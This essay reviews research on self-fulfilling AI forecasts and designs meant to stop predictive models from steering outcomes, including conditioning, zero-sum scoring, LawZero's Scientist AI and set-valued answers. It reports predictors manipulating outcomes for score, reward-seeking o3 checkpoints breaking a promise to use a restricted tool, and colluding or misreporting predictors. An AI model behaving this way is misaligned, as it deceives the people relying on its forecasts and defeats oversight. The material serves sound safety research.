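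Asking a model about an imaginary world doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its answer's effects on the real one. The post compares this to asking somebody whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction, but may still pick an answer to impress friends. In the same way, a model could be asked about a world where nobody reads its forecasts and still choose its answer for the effect on real readers.

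Consequence-blindness is hard to define because a forecast can affect the world in many ways. People react to it, other AIs anticipate it, similar models give matching answers, and it may change which questions people ask next. If a definition omits one of these effects, a model that meets the definition could still choose its forecasts to produce that effect.

It is also unclear how to train for this. One suggestion is to give the model a particular decision theory, a rule for how its choices should depend on their results. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so a model using it would disregard what its choice implies about the choices of similar models. A "lonely" version also ignores effects that work through other agents' reactions, including those of readers. But nobody knows how to control which decision theory a model learns, and Hubinger and colleagues aren't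 sure that a predictor has one.

### The cost of a world without powerful AI

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users will probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI at all. In their view, a weaker condition that excludes only hostile AIs would be enough to address a separate danger, that a model will imitate a hostile AI.

The answers would then describe a world quite unlike the reader's. As with Armstrong's oracle, this matters little for a mathematical proof, but it is a serious problem for the owners of the stock model, who would get a price from an economy without advanced AI. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the same point about policy, noting that people in a world without AI might do useful alignment research but wouldn't work out how to delay the release of dangerous systems.

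The condition also limits how good the answers can be. If a user asks for something beyond the abilities of any conceivable human society, the model will predict that an AI produced it, whatever the prompt says. Users can't avoid this by predicting a year of research, adding it to the prompt, and then predicting another year, because a year's work that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. They can run many short predictions in parallel, but some research has to be done in sequence.

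Despite all this, Hubinger and colleagues thought that careful conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They were comparing it with other ways of using very capable models, most of which they considered worse.

### Would a trained model behave this way?

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model might come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it on the effects of its forecasts.

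The model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. It might generalise badly from historical data, as Hubinger and colleagues fear. Developers might find a way to make powerful models without gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples to reduce its error. Or another process, such as economic competition, might select among whole models trained by gradient descent. A forecasting firm whose predictions come true keeps its customers, even if the predictions themselves caused the outcomes.

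In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested selection in a toy problem. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The inaccurate prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

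Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to influence their environment for later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now exploited their influence, even though the score and the problem had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition made users' interests drift earlier and further. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, stopped the effect in the toy problem but not in the recommender.

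The result for ordinary gradient descent supports the people who think the worry is overdone. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argues that a learner trained on past records has "no incentive whatsoever" to form the idea that its computations affect anything outside. A contributor to *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* argues, as commenters did about counterfactual oracles, that gradient descent doesn't reward a model for giving up accuracy now to get easier questions later.

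This is a good argument against any manipulation that reduces accuracy during training. It is weaker against a manipulative tendency that doesn't reduce accuracy because the situations that would trigger it never arise in training. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* asked why anyone would expect a predictor not to be myopic. A co-author replied that myopia was more likely, but that no training pressure produced it and nobody could yet test for it.

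The same post gives a better reason for optimism, which is that honest prediction is simpler. A model that reports its honest estimate only has to work out the probabilities and state them, while one that maximises its score must also calculate whether to report something else. That extra step never improves the score on historical data, so training should favour the honest policy.

An honest policy would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it wouldn't determine which forecast to report when there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would each be accurate if reported. Some factor unrelated to honesty would determine which one is reported.

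Ordinary use could supply that reason. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking the same question, with each new forecast taking account of how people responded to the last. In the bank example, a first answer of 70% would rise towards 90%, and a first answer of 30% would fall towards 10%. What happens to the bank therefore depends on the first answer, even though the model answers honestly every time.

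### What has changed since 2023

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, pre-training took the vast majority of the computing power used to train a language model. They expected later training mostly to bring out abilities the model already had. They also warned that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, might turn a predictor into something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that every leading AI company has since been expanding reinforcement learning.

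Their study looked for reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores it) will reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it.

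The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This weakens the argument from simplicity, which assumed that working out what the scorer rewards would be wasted effort. Here, behaviour depended more on that calculation as reinforcement learning increased. This makes Hudson's first route, a model that picks its answers by expected score, more plausible. But the tasks involved coding and honesty, not forecasts that could change their own outcomes. A model may give the answer a grader rewards without trying to make events match a prediction. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they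 tested.

The text that models learn from has changed too, because the web now contains a great deal of writing by earlier models. A new model's training data can include its predecessors' forecasts and people's responses to them. The new model's own forecasts played no part in those events, so training still doesn't reward it for influence, but the data helps it work out what its influence would be. The AI-written text also makes it harder to get the model to predict a world without AI. Hubinger and colleagues had considered filtering such text out of the training data so that the model would learn never to predict any, but they pointed out that this fails if even a little gets through.

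Current practice comes close to the dangerous case. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket, rewarding it with a version of the quadratic score. Every question had already been settled, though filters kept later information out of the model's web searches. Its answers in training therefore couldn't have affected any outcome, and honest reporting was the best policy. Training neither rewarded nor penalized the model for considering its own influence, which is the situation Hubinger and colleagues described. About three quarters of the questions concerned politics, cryptocurrency or finance, where a forecast that many people trusted could well affect the result.

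*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening the system collects forecasts about the next day, stores them, looks up the results a day later and updates the model. As long as nobody acts on the stored forecasts, this amounts to Armstrong's scheme with every answer erased. Many of the questions are also safe because a forecast can't affect the outcome, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will peak at 84 or 85°F. But with hardly any changes to the software, a company could run the same loop on forecasts that its customers were trading on, and the updates could then start to reward the model for influencing outcomes.

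Another approach leaves outcomes out of the reward. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a second language model grade the forecaster's research and reasoning without knowing what happened. They did this because outcomes arrive slowly and can reward lucky guesses, but it also means the forecaster gets no reward for making a prediction come true. On 126 Polymarket questions, its average squared error was 0.147, close to the human crowd's 0.134. However, the forecaster now has an incentive to please the grader, the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured.

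People seem ready to respond to AI predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which a supposed AI prediction led some participants to give up a guaranteed reward, even though the AI systems involved weren't predicting anything.

No direct test of self-fulfilling forecasting in a language model was found. In such a test, the model's forecast would change the outcome, and researchers would check whether the model takes advantage of this. Hubinger and colleagues sketched a simple test in 2023. Researchers would tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment those people will run next and how it will turn out. They would then ask again, this time saying that people will ignore the answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when told that people will follow its prediction, it may be choosing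 futures that are easy to predict.

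## Designs that let people read the forecast

A forecast about a world where nobody reads it can mislead the people who do read it. Four other designs let people read the forecast and act on it. They are meant to ensure either that the forecaster gains nothing from people's reactions or that it cannot choose among those reactions.

### Holding the outcome fixed during training

Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that count a forecast's error but ignore its effect on the outcome. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes the result, and asks which forecast would have scored best if the result had been the same whatever the forecast. In symbols, with f as the reaction function, the next forecast is

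pₜ₊₁ = the p that maximises S(p, f(pₜ)).

Repeated risk minimisation replaces each forecast pₜ with the one that would score best, on average, on the outcomes pₜ produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best replacement is f(pₜ), the probability of the outcome when the forecast is pₜ. The procedure therefore stops changing the forecast only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. A forecast at a fixed point is performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes it produced.

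Gradient descent can do the same in small steps. A stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating an update, excludes the forecast's influence on the outcome. In the bank example, the update is then zero at the accurate forecast of 90%, so the forecast stays there. If the calculation included that influence, the quadratic score would rise by about 0.01 for each extra percentage point, and training would push the forecast towards certainty.

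Ordinary training on recorded outcomes doesn't reward a model for influencing those outcomes, because it treats each one as a fixed label. Reinforcement learning can reward influence along with accuracy if the system tries several forecasts and reinforces whichever scored best after people reacted.

Holding the outcome fixed removes the pull towards extreme outcomes, but it doesn't rank the fixed points. The starting forecast determines which one training reaches, just as the first answer did when operators kept asking an honest model the same question. Oesterheld and colleagues think an accidental choice could be safer than one that serves a goal. That is reasonable if the worry is an AI with its own goals, but an accidental choice doesn't protect the bank's depositors.

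Retraining may also never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Earlier guarantees of convergence assumed that people react weakly and smoothly. When reactions are stronger, finding a single stable model can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method.

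Farina and Perdomo's solution is to keep the models from successive rounds and pick one at random for each use. This random mixture is nearly stable, however people react, if the learning method has low regret. Low regret means that over the whole run the method does almost as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. In the example, a learner that averages all past outcomes makes predictions that stay near one half.

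*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, known algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that are both stable and calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The algorithms need only observed outcomes, and the calibration error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outcomes.

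The same paper shows how little this can guarantee. Suppose the real chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher forecast is correct on average. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while a forecast of 0 or 100% would have an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. The purpose of the design is to keep an oracle from steering, but customers who compare forecasters by accuracy would prefer one that steers.

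### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson proposes asking the predictor for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. As with the paired Covid-19 forecasts, specifying the action keeps a forecast from changing the outcome it predicts, as long as the forecast can affect that outcome only through the reader's choice of action. But the predictor can still influence which action the reader takes.

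Hudson illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance after action A and a 25% chance after action B. The logarithmic rule scores the predictor only on the action taken, so a false forecast for the other action carries no penalty. If the predictor is honest about both actions, the decision maker chooses A, and the expected score is −0.693. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.562.

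Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the predictor is honest about the best action and that this action is chosen. There are two known ways to avoid this problem. The decision maker can choose at random, with some chance of taking each action, but must then sometimes take terrible ones. Or the decision maker can reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but must then specify what counts as good, which is the problem that oracles were supposed to avoid.

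Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores each relative to the others. For predictor i the score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors j.

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, and q gives the real probabilities after that action. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action raises everyone's accuracy score, so the gain cancels out.

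Suppose a decision maker consults two predictors and believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor claims that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly reports 50%, the decision maker still chooses A. The liar then scores −0.223 and the honest predictor +0.223. If the liar instead claims that B has a 60% chance, the decision maker chooses B, and the liar scores about −0.253. If both predictors understate A, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero, but either could have scored 0.223 by telling the truth.

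In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Another theorem shows that a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all predictors alike must be zero-sum to achieve this. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a zero-sum rule, so developers would have to build one in deliberately.

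Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the real probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with high expected value. Hudson deliberately let training reward the predictor for influencing the choice. Without the zero-sum score, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

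In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Training it against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence from the gradient calculation, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Training worked faster and better when the two forecasts differed slightly, perhaps because the decision maker then tried a wider range of actions.

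The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. If they don't, one predictor may gain by steering the decision maker towards an action that its rival forecasts poorly. Suppose the decision maker averages two forecasts and picks the action with the higher chance of success. Both predictors estimate 50% for action A, but for action B one estimates 40% and the other, which is better informed, correctly estimates 25%. If both report their estimates, the decision maker chooses A and both score zero. If the better-informed predictor instead reports 10% for A, the averages are 30% for A and 32.5% for B, so the decision maker chooses B and that predictor gains about 0.05. Hudson saw no such misreporting in the experiments, but the predictors there were versions of one model.

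The theorems also assume that the predictors reach an equilibrium. Collusion can't raise their combined score, so predictors whose only objective is the score have no joint reason to collude. But if their objectives also include the outcome, they can agree to give the same false forecast without lowering either one's score. Copies of one model may have little incentive to break the agreement, since whatever reasoning leads one to give the false forecast will probably lead the other to give it too.

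Even honest predictors keep some influence over the outcome if the listed actions are too coarse. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish to order. A forecast that the meal will disappoint might lead the professor to order something cheap. A decision maker can list actions in much finer detail, because repeatedly halving the list finds the best of a million options in about 20 comparisons. The method suits a single decision maker better than the bank, where thousands of depositors each decide for themselves.

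### Scientist AI and the "what if you answered q?" question

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, separates the predictor from the scaffold, the program that decides what to publish. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data in which most statements come with their source, so the data contain "a newspaper wrote that the bank is sound" instead of "the bank is sound". It is meant to output the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign given those data.

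Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, which means that what the predictor's published forecasts bring about must not affect how it is updated or which version is kept. This rule applies to training. The predictor does not have to be consequence-blind, and it still has to forecast the effects of its own answers.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes asking the predictor hypothetical questions about the probability of an event "if you were to output q", for different values of q. In the bank example, the answers would trace out the reaction function, and the predictor would never have to choose among the possible forecasts.

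The scaffold chooses which value of q to publish by looking for a fixed point, a value that the predictor would still predict after its publication. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them using written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If there are none, it can publish the value that comes closest. A guardrail then uses the predictor to compare the risk of publishing with the risk of not publishing, and withholds the forecast if publishing would add too much risk.

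For the newspaper, the harm criterion would select 10%, the fixed point at which the bank probably survives. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another criterion, choosing the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, it would select 60%, from which a small misjudgement could push the bank towards either survival or failure. Both criteria can be audited, but they could lead to opposite outcomes for the depositors.

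Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to illustrate the kind of steering that indifference to consequences would rule out. A marker moves one step left or right, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast between those limits is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 10 by forecasting that a move right is likely whenever the marker is below 10 and that a move left is likely whenever it is above.

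Suppose nothing in the predictor's prior beliefs distinguishes left from right. A predictor that is indifferent to consequences must then treat the mirror-image world in the same way, so it can't favour 10 over −10. It could still steer the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. They don't expect a predictor itself to be symmetric throughout training.

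### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the target, R is the highest proportion of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the proportion of dangerous predictors in a group. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small.

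The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Lasting harm to 100 users would require the predictor to miss 100 dangerous turns with each user. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the chance of missing all 10,000 turns would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that would lead the predictor towards such a pattern of errors.

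Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, however. A predictor that had learned one false rule, such as that flattery is harmless, could miss all 10,000 turns for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about harm, which should expose such a rule if the data show that flattery does harm. They call the independence calculation a heuristic and acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

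The bound also doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. One alarming forecast might be enough to start a bank run, so the newspaper would have to rely on the scaffold and guardrail. But the guardrail works only if silence is the cautious option. If the newspaper usually publishes a forecast every morning and skips a day, depositors may take the silence as bad news.

Bengio and colleagues leave out misuse, honest mistakes from poor data, deliberately slanted data and interactions between several such predictors. They also assume that a guarded system using the ideal probabilities would be safe enough. Their paper sets requirements for a system but doesn't provide a finished training algorithm.

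The hypothetical questions are also hard to answer, because only one forecast gets published each time and there is no data on what would have happened after the others. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering them accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor partly on small artificial cases in which forecasts change outcomes. That would teach it that forecasts can have effects, but perhaps not how much a forecast would frighten a particular bank's depositors.

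### Reporting a set instead of choosing

Heitzig objects to letting the oracle choose among fixed points, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. In the proposed design, a rule fixed in advance completely determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports.

A founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if reported, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would push the chance of success further from 0.8. Without a forecast, the chance is 0.4. Reporting any single number would therefore help determine the founder's future.

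Requiring only that the real chance fall somewhere in the reported set isn't enough. The sets containing only 0.1 and only 0.9 both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Let f(C) be the real chance of success if people take the set C as the answer. A set is strongly self-consistent if

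C = { f(C′) : C′ is any subset of C }.

However readers narrow the answer, the outcome is still in the set, and each value in the set would result from some way of narrowing the answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

To find this set, the oracle starts with the chance when it gives no answer, here 0.4. It works out how people would react to that value and adds the resulting chance, about 0.31. It then does the same for every subset of the values it has so far, and repeats this until no new values appear. This may take infinitely many steps, but rounding the answers outwards to a fixed precision makes the process stop.

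In the startup example, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered points above, including 0.31 and 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the calculation starts at 0.4, below the tipping point at 0.8, and moves down from there. Heitzig's even-handed variant, which must include the starting value and all the self-fulfilling forecasts, gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. If everyone took that range as the answer, the real chance of success would be about 0.41.

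Heitzig defends the smaller answer by arguing that people who start from 0.4 won't reach the optimistic outcomes by themselves. But the founder may have asked in order to find out whether success was possible if investors had confidence. The even-handed range includes that possibility, but it is so wide that it would seldom help an investor decide whether to put money in.

A version of the rule that allows only unbroken ranges gives simpler answers. Suppose people who hear a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number within it. If the chance of a bank run without a forecast were 30%, the oracle would report 10% to 30%. If it were 70%, the oracle would report 70% to 90%. The second answer is neutral in Heitzig's sense, but it could still help cause the failure of a bank that a forecast of 10% would have saved. A Scientist AI scaffold that preferred the least harmful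 fixed point would publish 10%, because its designers had specified that bank runs are harmful.

In Heitzig's scheme, a person must still decide beforehand between the smallest set and the even-handed one. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to sets that it never publishes, which Heitzig lists as an open question. A predictor with slanted estimates could therefore still influence the answer, even though the rule leaves it nothing to choose. To avoid rewarding this, Heitzig would train the predictor on the accuracy of its individual estimates and prevent any training signal from passing back through the search that selects the set. Like a stop-gradient, this controls what training rewards but doesn't guarantee what the predictor learns.
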